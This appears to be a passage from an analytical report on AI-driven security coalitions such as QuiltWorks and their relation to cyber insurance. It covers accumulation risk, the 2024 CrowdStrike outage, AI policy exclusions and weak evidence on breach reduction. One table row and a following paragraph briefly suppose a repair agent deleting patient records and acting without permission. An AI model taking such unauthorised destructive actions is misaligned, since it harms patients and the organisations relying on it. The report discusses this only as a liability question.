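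CrowdStrike had already worked with insurers through Falcon for Insurability, which it started in 2024. The programme let six insurers, including Coalition and Resilience, offer clients its Falcon software at preferred rates. CrowdStrike (2024) advertised a saving on the software, not on the insurance, and presented the programme as a way to help companies qualify for cover.

| Offer | Finding weaknesses | Repair | Insurance benefit |
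|---|---|---|---|
| InsureTrust, around 2000 | Auditors tested the network | Instructions for rebuilding it | Cover arranged by the broker |
| Cisco, Apple, Aon and Allianz, 2018 | Aon's assessment | Recommendations and security products | Lower retention, or none, for some clients |
| Google Cloud, Allianz and Munich Re, 2021 | Automated report on cloud security | Left to the client | Special policy, with the price linked to security |
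| QuiltWorks, 2026 | Assessment and AI scan of code | Integrators can change the code | No published terms |

Security vendors have also offered warranties that pay for break-ins. In 2014 the security firm WhiteHat offered to refund its fee and pay the first $250,000 of costs if intruders broke into a customer's systems. CrowdStrike announced a $1 million warranty in 2018, and Kroll, now a QuiltWorks member, did the same in 2022. The conditions can make the full amount hard to collect. Two of the warranties that Woods and Wolff examined paid at most $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need at least 1,000 infected machines to receive $1 million.

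In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore analysed 15 of these promises and concluded that they transferred little risk to the vendor. Coalition, which sells a competing product, reports in *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* that by 2022 CrowdStrike had not paid a claim in four years, and calls this proof that warranties are largely marketing. The lack of claims may partly mean that Falcon works, but the narrow terms probably explain much of it.

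CrowdStrike's claim to be first is therefore true only in a narrow sense. None of these earlier bundles used frontier AI to search a client's own code or included a group of large integrators to repair it. But QuiltWorks has so far promised clients less on insurance than the 2018 and 2021 bundles did.

### Whether insurers can enforce good security

The hope that insurers will make their clients safer is about as old as cyber insurance. Woods and Moore trace it to a 2001 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expected every organisation to buy cover and to choose its computer systems partly to lower its premiums. An insurer sees losses at thousands of companies, so it should learn which precautions work. It can then charge careful clients less and turn the worst ones away. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) argued that insurers could do far more about cyber risk than they were.

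Another argument for insurers is that they can profit from security benefits that a company ignores when it decides how much to spend. If the company removes a weakness that intruders could use to reach its suppliers, the suppliers become safer too, and an insurer that covers all of them would profit.

Woods and Moore compared these hopes with earlier studies and their own interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, and found little enforcement. The underwriters gave discounts for a general impression of good security but couldn't price individual measures. "It is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs," one said. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues had examined the pricing formulas that insurers filed with US regulators and found that 45 percent didn't include information security. Policies rarely required clients to keep installing patches.

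The main obstacle was competition. If an insurer asked difficult questions, brokers could take the client to one that asked fewer. The discounts that did exist often rewarded companies for precautions they had already taken. Woods and Moore compare saying that such discounts improve security to saying that student cinema tickets encourage people to go to university.

Insurers became stricter when they started losing money. Woods and Wolff report that the median large US cyber insurer spent 23.4 percent of its premiums on claims in 2018 and 76.9 percent by the end of 2021, after a wave of ransomware. Insurers began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) and software, such as Falcon, that detects attacks on individual machines. Results stabilised in 2022, though Woods and Wolff caution that the war in Ukraine may have contributed by disrupting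 the ransomware gangs.

Insurers can enforce some precautions, at least when enough of them insist on them at the same time. QuiltWorks would help insurers check whether a client makes its repairs, but it wouldn't stop the client from switching to an insurer that doesn't check.

A rule with a clear deadline may be easier to enforce than a general demand for good security. Woods cites a clause from the large US insurer Chubb that makes a client bear more of the loss if it has left the exploited flaw unpatched for 46 days, and still more after 90, 180 and 365 days. QuiltWorks records would show how long the flaw had been open, which could prevent an argument over what counts as reasonable care.

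Woods, who by 2024 was also working as a researcher at Coalition, expected partnerships with technology companies to give insurers the information they lacked. But he and Moore had earlier found a danger in such partnerships. Some underwriters got free advice from security vendors and in return recommended those vendors to clients, or even required their products. Woods and Moore feared this could distort underwriters' views of which precautions work. The same could happen in QuiltWorks, where insurers would learn about a client's risk from a company that sells the remedy.

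### When scan results count against the client

Suppose our hospital states on its insurance application that it repairs every critical flaw within 30 days, but a QuiltWorks scan shows 40 critical flaws open for more than 60 days. The insurer may raise the price if it sees the scan before selling the policy. If it sees the scan only after a break-in, it may refuse to pay, arguing that the hospital misled it.

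Travelers, a large American insurer, made that kind of argument against International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. In March 2022 the president of ICS signed a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication, and Travelers sold ICS a policy that began on 4 April. The policy provided $1 million of cover, according to Reed Smith (2022). In May, ransomware hit ICS. According to Browne Jacobson, Travelers then discovered that ICS used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for its server or other systems.

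Travelers denied the claim and sued in July to cancel the policy. ICS agreed to the cancellation seven weeks later. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the two sides asked the court to treat the policy as void from the beginning, which left ICS without cover for any claim. Because ICS agreed, the court never had to decide how inaccurate an application must be before an insurer can cancel. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* warned clients that the lesson would still apply after the case ended.

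The dispute was over a written statement and didn't involve any coalition's scan data. A scan before the sale might even have helped ICS, because Travelers could have asked ICS to protect the other systems before selling it the policy. An insurer that has accurate scan results when it sells a policy would probably find it harder to argue later that the client deceived it. Results that reach the insurer only after the sale don't protect the client in this way.

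Better data may not replace the questionnaires either. Woods and Wolff found that many insurers with direct access to a client's security data still ask for a questionnaire, possibly because a signed statement is more useful in court. The hospital could then end up with a signed questionnaire and a scan record that contradicts it.

It is hard to know how often insurers refuse claims for such reasons. Coalition says that it has never published data on denials and that the widely repeated figures of 40 and 44 percent don't appear in the reports people cite for them. Woods cites a survey of 5,600 IT professionals in which insurers paid at least some of the costs in 98 percent of incidents. A partial payment could still leave a client with a large bill, but cases as bad as ICS's seem rare. Refusing claims can also hurt an insurer's reputation with the brokers who bring it clients.

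A higher price is the more likely harm, and it could fall on the wrong clients. Suppose two hospitals run the same software, but only one scans it with a frontier model, and it finds 5,000 flaws. An underwriter who only counted known flaws would charge that hospital more, which would discourage both from scanning. Basing the price on how quickly hospitals repair flaws would be fairer, but a hospital could still improve its record by leaving its worst system out of the scan.

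A QuiltWorks scan is also more revealing than most of what insurers collect now. Coalition and Resilience mainly examine the parts of a client's systems that an outside attacker could see, whereas QuiltWorks can examine private source code. In Google's programme, the client itself sent the report to the insurers, but CrowdStrike hasn't published whether QuiltWorks clients have the same control. Before the first scan, the hospital should get a written agreement on which results its insurer will see and whether the insurer may use them to dispute a claim.

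## Losses that hit many policyholders at once, and what policies exclude

An underwriter can judge the hospital's scan results correctly and still suffer heavy losses if attackers use the flaw in its gateway to break into 300 other clients in the same week. Underwriters can't detect this accumulation risk by judging clients one at a time.

### A thousand clients and one bad year

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 2 percent chance of a claim in any year. It expects 20 claims. If the losses are independent, the total usually lands within about four claims of that:

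√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

Now suppose that some of the risk comes from a product that many clients use. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of an event that hits 30 percent of the clients, and all other causes give each client a 1.7 percent chance of a claim. The average is still about 20:

(1,000 × 0.017) + (0.01 × 300) = 20

In an ordinary year, however, the insurer gets about 17 claims. In the bad year it gets 300 from the event and about 12 from the other 700 clients:

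300 + (700 × 0.017) ≈ 312

If each client pays the manufacturer's $60,000 premium and each claim costs $1.5 million, the insurer collects $60 million a year. Claims cost it $25.5 million in an ordinary year and $468 million in the bad year, which is nearly eight years of premiums.

Adding clients, which is how insurers normally protect themselves against bad luck, hardly helps against the shared event. With 10,000 independent clients, the usual spread in claims would shrink from 22 percent of the average to 7 percent, but the shared event would still hit 3,000 clients and bring almost 16 times the average number of claims.

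Past claims are also a poor guide. The chance of going ten years without the event is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, so an insurer with a decade of records would probably conclude that its clients' risk was 1.7 percent.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, says the defining challenge of this cycle is accumulation, the risk that one event will cause losses for many policyholders at once (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Three providers hold over 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025.

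Insurers can pass some of this risk to reinsurers, or to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined disaster happens. In 2025 insurers sold more than $1.3 billion in cyber catastrophe bonds. The invented insurer would need $408 million beyond its premiums in the bad year, so that sum would cover the shortfalls of about three insurers of its size.

### Repairs to shared software

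Suppose a coalition repairs the flaws most likely to cause the shared event and halves the event's yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The event adds about 295 claims to an ordinary year, so the repairs prevent 0.005 × 295, or about 1.5 claims a year on average. Halving one client's ordinary risk, from 1.7 to 0.85 percent, prevents only 0.0085 claims a year. The shared repairs therefore prevent as many claims on average as halving the ordinary risk at about 170 clients. They also halve the chance of a shared event that could bankrupt the insurer.

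An insurer therefore has a good reason to help the maintainers of a library like wolfSSL, even though it sells them no policy. But its competitors benefit too, so an insurer with 5 percent of the market that acted alone would pay the whole cost and get about 5 percent of the benefit. Several insurers in one coalition could share the cost, but QuiltWorks has published no shared budget.

The clients also have to install the fix. If half the exposed clients install it before the attack, the event affects 15 percent of the portfolio and the insurer receives about 164 claims in the bad year instead of 312.

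### The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage

A coalition can also add to accumulation risk by putting many clients on one vendor's software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon sensor on Windows computers. The update made the sensor look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, so the mistake crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

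Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was much larger than one would expect from that percentage.

Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent of it, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both estimates date from the first days after the outage, and their wide ranges suggest how uncertain the losses still were.

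Insurance covered a small share of the losses, partly because large companies have large retentions, the amount they must bear themselves before insurance pays. Cover for lost business also usually starts only after a waiting period of several hours, and some policies covered attacks but not a supplier's mistake.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) cites the outage as an example of one failure causing losses at many companies. Allen also argues that ordinary cyber losses are easier to contain than failures of a widely used AI model, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. That is true of many breaches, but the outage is a strong counterexample.

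A coalition could make the average client safer and the insurer's worst year worse. Suppose all 1,000 clients join one, and better repairs cut their ordinary risk from 1.7 to 1.2 percent. They now all run the same sensor, which brings a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a failure that causes 600 claims:

(1,000 × 0.012) + (0.01 × 300) + (0.005 × 600) = 18

The average falls from 20 claims to 18, but the worst single event now causes about 605 claims instead of 312. A short outage usually costs a client much less than ransomware, so the 605 claims might still cost less in total than the 312. That would not be true if an attacker took over the update system and used it to lock every client's files.

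This example probably overstates the added risk. Many QuiltWorks clients already used Falcon, and those that didn't probably ran a competing sensor that could also fail. Since 2024, CrowdStrike has released this type of update in stages and let clients delay it, which should stop a bad update before it reaches most machines. An insurer can also limit how many of its clients depend on one vendor. Coalition's premium credit is sensible in this respect because clients can get it with either CrowdStrike's or SentinelOne's service.

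Reinsurance News reports that AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, has warned that selling cover to huge numbers of small firms could create accumulation risk if the same event hits many of them. A service provider that looks after 200 dental practices can patch all their systems in two days, but an intruder who steals the provider's login might reach all 200 just as quickly.

### A shared store of unrepaired flaws

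A vendor that scans many clients may hold a list of their unrepaired flaws. An intruder who copied the list would know how to get into each client's systems. The list might also include working exploits, since scanning systems write them to confirm their findings.

In November, Anthropic had a private list of more than 31,000 candidate flaws that outside firms hadn't checked, many of them in code that other companies build into their products. Someone who stole the list could use one good finding to attack thousands of organisations.

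The hospital should keep the list because defenders need it to make repairs. But it could require its vendor to store exploits on the hospital's own systems and delete them once the repairs are finished. It could also give its insurer only the number of open flaws and the time each repair took, since an underwriter doesn't need instructions for breaking in.

### Unpatched software and widespread events

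Insurers also limit their losses through policy wording. Under Chubb's clause on unpatched software, a client starts to bear more of the loss 45 days after the flaw is entered in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Suppose attackers enter the hospital through a flaw that has been public for 120 days and cause a loss of $1.6 million. The hospital has a $100,000 retention, so the insurer would normally pay $1.5 million. If the clause makes the hospital bear 25 percent of that amount (an invented share), the insurer pays $1.125 million and the hospital pays $475,000 instead of $100,000.

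A 45-day limit is demanding, since the median time Verizon reported for fully patching a known exploited flaw was 43 days. The number of published flaws has doubled, so clients have more deadlines to meet. Some old equipment will never get a fix, so the hospital should ask before signing whether a virtual patch counts as a repair.

The clause has less effect on flaws that a QuiltWorks scan finds in a client's own code. Those flaws normally don't enter the public database, so the 45-day period doesn't start. An insurer that wanted to penalise slow repair of those flaws would need different wording.

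Chubb has also introduced separate terms for widespread events, in which one attack or failure hits many unconnected organisations. Such events include attacks through a software supplier and mass exploitation of a severe flaw. A policy can set a different limit, retention or client's share of the loss for them.

Suppose the manufacturer's policy has its usual $5 million limit but pays at most $1 million for a widespread event. If the same $1.6 million loss is part of such an event, the insurer pays $1 million instead of $1.5 million. If all 1,000 clients in the invented portfolio have this limit, the bad year costs the insurer about $318 million instead of $468 million. The clients bear the other $150 million, so the total loss is unchanged.

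War exclusions can have a similar effect, though their wording causes disputes. Allen describes one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion in losses from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

### The attacker's AI and the client's AI

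People discussing insurance and AI often confuse an ordinary break-in by an attacker who used AI with harm caused by the client's own AI system, such as a hospital chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose.

A cyber policy generally covers a break-in whether the attacker found the flaw with an AI model or by reading the code. Allen describes an analysis of 14 AI risks across eight types of business insurance, which found that 90 of the 112 combinations of risk and insurance type were excluded. Privacy and security breaches involving AI were among the few exceptions, with cover available under cyber policies. An AI exclusion in another policy therefore doesn't mean a hospital has lost its ransomware cover.

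| Event | Whose AI | Where the hospital would look for cover |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a model to find a flaw and locks the hospital's files | Attacker's | Cyber policy |
| A criminal imitates the finance director's voice and obtains a payment | Attacker's | Crime policy, or fraud cover in a cyber policy |
| A chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice | Hospital's | Liability policy, unless it excludes AI |
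| A repair agent deletes patient records | Hospital's or integrator's | Uncertain, depending on the wording and the contract |

The last case matters most to a coalition that uses AI to repair software. Allen reports that security chiefs are advised to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does without permission. The hospital and the integrator should agree on who would pay for a mistake before the hospital lets an agent change its systems.

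### What RAND found in the filings

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read policy wording that insurers had filed with US state regulators. The research organisation RAND published their findings on 16 September as *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, some insurers excluded AI losses and others covered specified ones, but the largest group did neither. That group's policies are "silent" on AI, so whether they cover an AI loss depends on wording written before the question of AI losses arose.

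AI exclusions range from narrow to extremely broad. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader one that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It also applies to a company's dealings with AI vendors and its public statements about AI.

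A clause that broad could affect a company that uses AI only to find flaws. If investors sued its directors for ignoring a scan that warned of a break-in, the directors' insurer could argue that the claim involves the use of AI and refuse to pay. A court might reject that argument, but the directors would first have to contest the insurer's refusal.

Munich Re covers losses when a client's model performs worse than promised, and Coalition covers some AI-related security failures and payment fraud, including fraud that uses deepfakes. The specialist companies Armilla and AIUC sell separate AI policies.

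Romanosky and Robinson identified the silent group by elimination and had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's exclusions. Insurers also may not use the exclusions they file. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026 and reports that regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests, but AIG had no current plans to apply its own.

RAND's evidence on exclusions also covers only part of the cyber insurance market. It comes from the admitted market, in which insurers file their policies with state regulators. Admitted insurers wrote 28 percent of US cyber premiums in 2025, according to the NAIC.

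Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that liability policies already cover harm from AI even if they don't mention it, and that fears about insuring such harm will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. RAND thinks that leaving AI unmentioned keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. Both can be right, since a client may win in court but wait years to be paid.

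Broad exclusions would replace that uncertainty with a different problem. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh, a QuiltWorks member, has a financial interest because it makes money by arranging cover, but the Berkley wording supports Doyle's point.

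RAND also examined how AI could cause many claims at once. Attackers can use it to speed up familiar attacks, and many companies can depend on the same model. Such shared dependence is a problem for a coalition even if the model never fails outright. If the model it scans with consistently misses one type of flaw, every client may keep that flaw while believing that the scan was thorough.

### CSIS's four proposals

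Allen says insurers are retreating from AI cover because they lack loss data and cannot check how clients use AI. The CSIS report proposes a national database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports and mandatory reports for severe cases in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It also proposes a working group of state and federal officials that would limit overly broad exclusions and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar requirement for cyber losses, starting in 2019.

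The third proposal is government help with catastrophic AI losses. Each company or its insurer would pay the first layer of losses, an industry fund the second, and the government only losses above that. Allen cites a sketch by AIUC and others in which the first layer is about $500 million and the second is tens of billions. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that AIUC estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. AIUC sells AI insurance, and nobody has the claims history to check such an estimate.

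The order of payment matters because insurers that expect the government to pay have less reason to press for repairs. The definition of a catastrophe matters just as much. Allen would limit the scheme to failures of AI models, so it might not cover the event a QuiltWorks insurer should fear most, an attack in which criminals use AI to exploit an ordinary software flaw at thousands of companies.

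Finally, Allen wants governments to license independent organisations to verify companies' AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the report. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Allen replies that the proposed laws would ban verifiers from owning shares in the companies they check. That would remove one conflict of interest, but developers would still pay their verifiers. QuiltWorks could still usefully adopt the rule, since CrowdStrike both assesses clients and sells them remedies.

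### Why prices fell while the warnings grew

Cyber insurance became cheaper in 2026 while prominent people were warning that attacks would get worse. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Marsh's worldwide index of cyber prices fell 4 percent in the third quarter, its 13th fall in a row. US prices were flat after a long decline. In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) had suggested that rising losses were bringing US prices close to their floor.

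In May, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan, called cyber the bank's biggest risk (Fortune, 2026). By October he was saying that AI had increased the risk tenfold (Sellers, 2026). William Altman of CyberCube gave insurers one reason for concern. Ransomware used to require a paid team, which limited how many companies were worth attacking. If AI does most of the work, gangs may find even a dental practice worth attacking.

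One explanation for the low prices is that insurers haven't seen the predicted losses. Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, told a conference in June that "we are in the same arms race we were before AI". *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) reports that he accused the media of exaggerating the danger and thought defenders had the advantage. There is a reasonable case for this view, since selected defenders got Mythos Preview before the public did, and software owners can repair their code once they find a flaw. Everest also stands to lose money if Williamson is wrong, although an insurer that sells cyber cover has little reason to alarm its investors.

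Some claims data support Williamson. Hinton reports that US cyber claims rose 20 percent in 2025 while the number of policies rose 33 percent, so claims per policy fell by about 10 percent. Many of the new policies were small additions to other business insurance, however, and probably produce fewer claims. Among Chubb's largest clients, claims became rarer but their average cost doubled:

2024: 15 claims per 100 policies × $2.2 million = $33 million

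2025: 10 claims per 100 policies × $4.4 million = $44 million

The other explanation is that competition has pushed prices down despite the risk. WatersTechnology's *Cyber insurance premiums dropped unexpectedly in 2025* attributes that year's fall to competition and reports that premiums across Lockton's cyber clients dropped 11 percent, even as attacks became more frequent and severe. Marsh's index also supports this explanation. Overall commercial insurance prices fell 5 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and property prices fell 10 percent, which better computer security can't explain. Marsh attributes the declines to strong profits, new insurers and cheap reinsurance.

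US cyber insurers spent 53 percent of their premiums on claims in 2025, up from 48.7 percent. Lower prices could account for much of the rise, because an 8 percent price cut with unchanged claims would produce nearly the same increase. Insurers as a group still had 47 percent left for expenses and profit, so they could afford to compete. But Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that claims by third parties, such as customers whose data leaked, are rising. Those cases can take years to settle, so the 2025 claims may end up costing more.

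Competition is the better-supported explanation. The 2025 figures also aren't enough to determine whether AI has made attacks more costly, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after the year ended.

Even if Williamson is right about ordinary break-ins, insurers could still badly underprice a shared event. In the invented portfolio, an insurer that ignores the 1 percent event expects 17 claims a year instead of 20 and can charge about 15 percent less. It will win clients from more careful competitors and look like the better business in nine decades out of ten.

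## Evidence on whether the coalitions reduce breaches

By early December 2026, none of the coalitions had published a study of whether its clients suffer fewer or smaller breaches, and no outside researcher appears to have done one either. An insurer therefore has to guess whether a repair service cuts a client's yearly risk from, say, 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Part of the reason is that the coalitions are new. Even Project Glasswing was only eight months old. The coalitions have published many other figures, which are easy to mistake for evidence of safety.

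If a scan finds 5,000 flaws at a hospital and the hospital repairs 200 of them and installs the fixes, the flaws found are activity and the installed fixes are output. The outcome is whether intruders break in less often or do less damage. Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee that the hospital will fix more, and fixing 200 flaws won't reduce breaches if no attacker would ever have used them.

### What each coalition publishes

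The results CrowdStrike has published measure activity rather than reductions in breaches. The "early results" it listed in May were the 45 million findings at one client and 27 AI agents that Accenture had built on Falcon to automate assessment, ranking and reporting. CrowdStrike has not published any results from the claims data that its insurance partners were to feed back. Kunapuli, writing for Kroll, a coalition member, suggests a higher standard, listing the ability to "demonstrate that risk has decreased" among the things that will make a company resilient.

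Palo Alto Networks has mostly published the reach of its sales effort and the findings of its scanner, NOVA. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company had briefed more than 1,000 security teams by August and introduced hundreds of customers to its service. The company has better figures for its own products, and Digital Today reports that it scanned more than 130 of them, patched all 75 flaws it found and knew of no attack that had exploited those flaws.

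That is the closest any coalition's figures come to measuring an outcome, but it is weak evidence. If attackers use about 1.4 percent of flaws, the chance that they would have used none of these 75 anyway is 0.986⁷⁵, or about 35 percent. Attackers often target security products, so the real chance is probably lower, but a month is also little time for an attack to appear.

OpenAI reports the most output. *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between March and late June, its scanning tool, Codex Security, examined more than 30,000 codebases. People marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. The automatic count is about seven times the human one, and OpenAI doesn't break down either by severity, so it's hard to tell how many dangerous flaws are gone. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) told customers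 that a vulnerability report "does not protect an organization". Yet under the heading "Real-world impact", OpenAI lists only two flaws that its researchers found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Google had fixed one of them.

Glasswing has one reported case of a prevented loss. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This benefit did not come from repairing software, and the bank's ordinary checks might also have caught the fraud.

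| | Activity | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuiltWorks | 45 million findings at one client, 27 agents built | None published | None published |
| Palo Alto Networks | 14,090 open-source findings, 1,000 teams briefed | 75 flaws patched in its own products | No known attacks through those 75 |
| Glasswing | 37,966 candidate flaws | 629 patched upstream | One prevented fraud |
| Daybreak | 30,000 codebases scanned | 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed | None published |

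Case studies from related companies aren't much better evidence. Resilience's *Textile Manufacturing Leader Reduces Security Planning Time by Half* (2026) describes work from before QuiltWorks, and its main result is faster planning. Anthropic's *Cogent resolves security threats 97% faster with Claude* has a more useful measure. It reports that customers of Cogent, a security company outside the coalitions, cut the time that critical flaws stayed open by 97 percent. But it gives neither the starting time nor a comparison with companies that didn't use Cogent.

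### What insurers counted in 2025

Insurers can measure whether breaches fall, which the vendors haven't done, because they count the incidents that cost their clients money. Their latest full-year figures are for 2025, so they can't show whether the coalitions reduce breaches, but they show how many losses a repair service might prevent.

According to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), the insurer Coalition received 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025. Of these, 58 percent involved a hijacked business email account or a fraudulent payment, and better patching prevents few such losses. Ransomware claims came to 0.32 per 100 policies, and 38 percent of those attacks began with a software exploit:

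0.32% × 0.38 ≈ 0.12%

About one client in 800 had a ransomware claim that began with an exploited flaw. These cases made up about 8 percent of all claims. Some data thefts also begin with a flaw, so repairs could prevent a somewhat larger share of claims, though still far less than a client might expect after hearing of 45 million vulnerabilities.

Remote-access systems account for a larger share of losses than of attacks. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) traces 24 percent of attacks to these systems, at an average cost of $433,000, and 52 percent to email, at $109,000. Multiplying each share by its average cost puts remote access at roughly half the total. However, some of the remote-access intruders used a stolen password, and no patch would have stopped them.

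The insurers don't agree on whether losses are getting worse. Here are their average costs per claim, including the Chubb figures from Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026):

| Insurer and clients | 2025 average | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition, all clients | $116,000 | Down 19% |
| At-Bay, all clients | $221,000 | Up 2% |
| Chubb, small and midsize clients | $142,000 | Down 34% |
| Chubb, middle market | $759,000 | Up 23% |

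Some of the differences come from accounting, since At-Bay includes an estimate of what unfinished claims will eventually cost, and others come from the mix of clients or a few very large losses. Average costs moved by 20 percent or more in both directions in a year without any coalition, so if CrowdStrike announced next year that its clients' average loss had fallen by a fifth, that alone would not be a reason to credit QuiltWorks.

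### "73 percent fewer claims"

Coalition has long claimed that its combination of insurance, scanning and warnings, which it calls Active Insurance, works. Coalition (2025) said its clients had 73 percent fewer claims than the industry average. Robert Jones, Coalition's head of claims, concluded in Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly* (2025) that the data "clearly demonstrates one thing: Active Insurance works". If that were right, it would be encouraging for QuiltWorks, which promises something similar.

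Coalition explains the calculation in a footnote to its *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025). It divided the number of claims on standalone cyber policies that US insurers reported to the NAIC by the average number of such policies in force, then compared the result with its own claim rate. Both rates are for 2023, although Coalition's *5 key takeaways from Activate 2025* (2025) gives the year as 2024. Coalition still shows the 73 percent figure on a page of advice about this autumn's PHP flaws.

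Coalition deserves credit for using regulators' data and publishing its method, which is more than most vendors do. The result has also been fairly stable. In May 2024 a Coalition representative told regulators that its clients had 64 percent fewer claims than the market (NAIC 2024). But the comparison does not account for client size, which matters a great deal.

At-Bay publishes claim rates by company size, as index numbers. For 2025 the index was 94 for companies with revenue under $25 million, 294 for those between $25 million and $100 million, and 631 for larger ones. Suppose clients of the same size are equally safe at two insurers, but one insurer has 90 percent small clients, 8 percent midsize and 2 percent large, while the other has 40, 30 and 30 percent.

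Mostly small clients: (0.90 × 94) + (0.08 × 294) + (0.02 × 631) ≈ 121

Mixed clients: (0.40 × 94) + (0.30 × 294) + (0.30 × 631) ≈ 315

An insurer with mostly small clients can have 62 percent fewer claims without making anyone safer. Coalition's actual mix of client sizes isn't public, but its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders, most of which must be fairly small. Chubb's largest clients filed about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, more than six times Coalition's rate, but that doesn't mean Chubb makes its clients less safe.

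Coalition and other insurers may also count claims differently. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) counts first-party claims, for the client's own losses, and third-party claims, such as lawsuits from customers. One break-in can produce both. If Coalition counts it once and other insurers count it twice, the comparison favors Coalition.

Coalition also scans applicants for insurance and can reject those with dangerous systems. Rejecting them lowers its claim rate without improving any company's security, unless rejected applicants repair their systems to get cover. Coalition's warnings probably prevent some break-ins, but the 73 percent figure doesn't measure how many.

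### When careful firms choose the service

Clients also select themselves, so they may have fewer breaches than other firms even if the service does nothing. Suppose 10,000 firms are split evenly between careful ones, with a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach, and careless ones, with a 3 percent chance. Two thousand firms buy a security service that has no effect. Careful firms are more likely to buy it, so 1,600 of the buyers are careful. The expected yearly breach rate is then 1.4 percent among buyers and 2.15 percent among the rest.

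Buyers: (1,600 × 0.01) + (400 × 0.03) = 28 breaches, or 1.4%

Others: (3,400 × 0.01) + (4,600 × 0.03) = 172 breaches, or 2.15%

The useless service appears to cut breaches by 35 percent. Selection can also make a good service look harmful, if firms mostly buy it after a bad scare.

At-Bay reports that no customer of its monitoring service filed a claim in 2025 for an attack by Akira, the gang behind more than 40 percent of At-Bay's ransomware claims. This result is hard to interpret because At-Bay doesn't give the number of customers. If Coalition's ransomware rate also applied to At-Bay's clients, a typical client's chance of an Akira claim was about 0.13 percent. With 1,000 customers, there would be about a 28 percent chance of no Akira claims even if the service did nothing. With 5,000, the chance would be about 1 in 600, so luck would be an unlikely explanation, but the service's customers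 might still have had fewer claims because they were more careful firms to begin with.

At-Bay also found that every Akira victim that escaped encryption had round-the-clock monitoring, but judging whether the monitoring helped requires knowing how many monitored firms Akira did encrypt. At-Bay's finding that 60 percent of Akira's victims had leading software for detecting attacks on individual machines is similarly hard to interpret without knowing what share of all its clients had such software. If the share were 80 percent, for example, the finding would suggest that the software helps.

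At-Bay's "99.999% incident avoidance rate" is even less useful. It implies one incident in 100,000. If that were per policy year, there would be only about one incident in the insurer's whole claims study, which covers just over 100,000 policy years. The rate is probably based on a much smaller unit than a customer's year, such as an alert.

The insurance broker Marsh's 2023 study *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* looked at patching more directly, comparing organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. The 24 percent that said they patched high-severity flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have had an incident. This is the most relevant of the insurance studies, because the coalitions are supposed to speed up patching. But organisations that patch within a week usually have good staff and a decent budget, and probably do many other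 things well. The answers were also self-reported, and Marsh sells advice on improving them.

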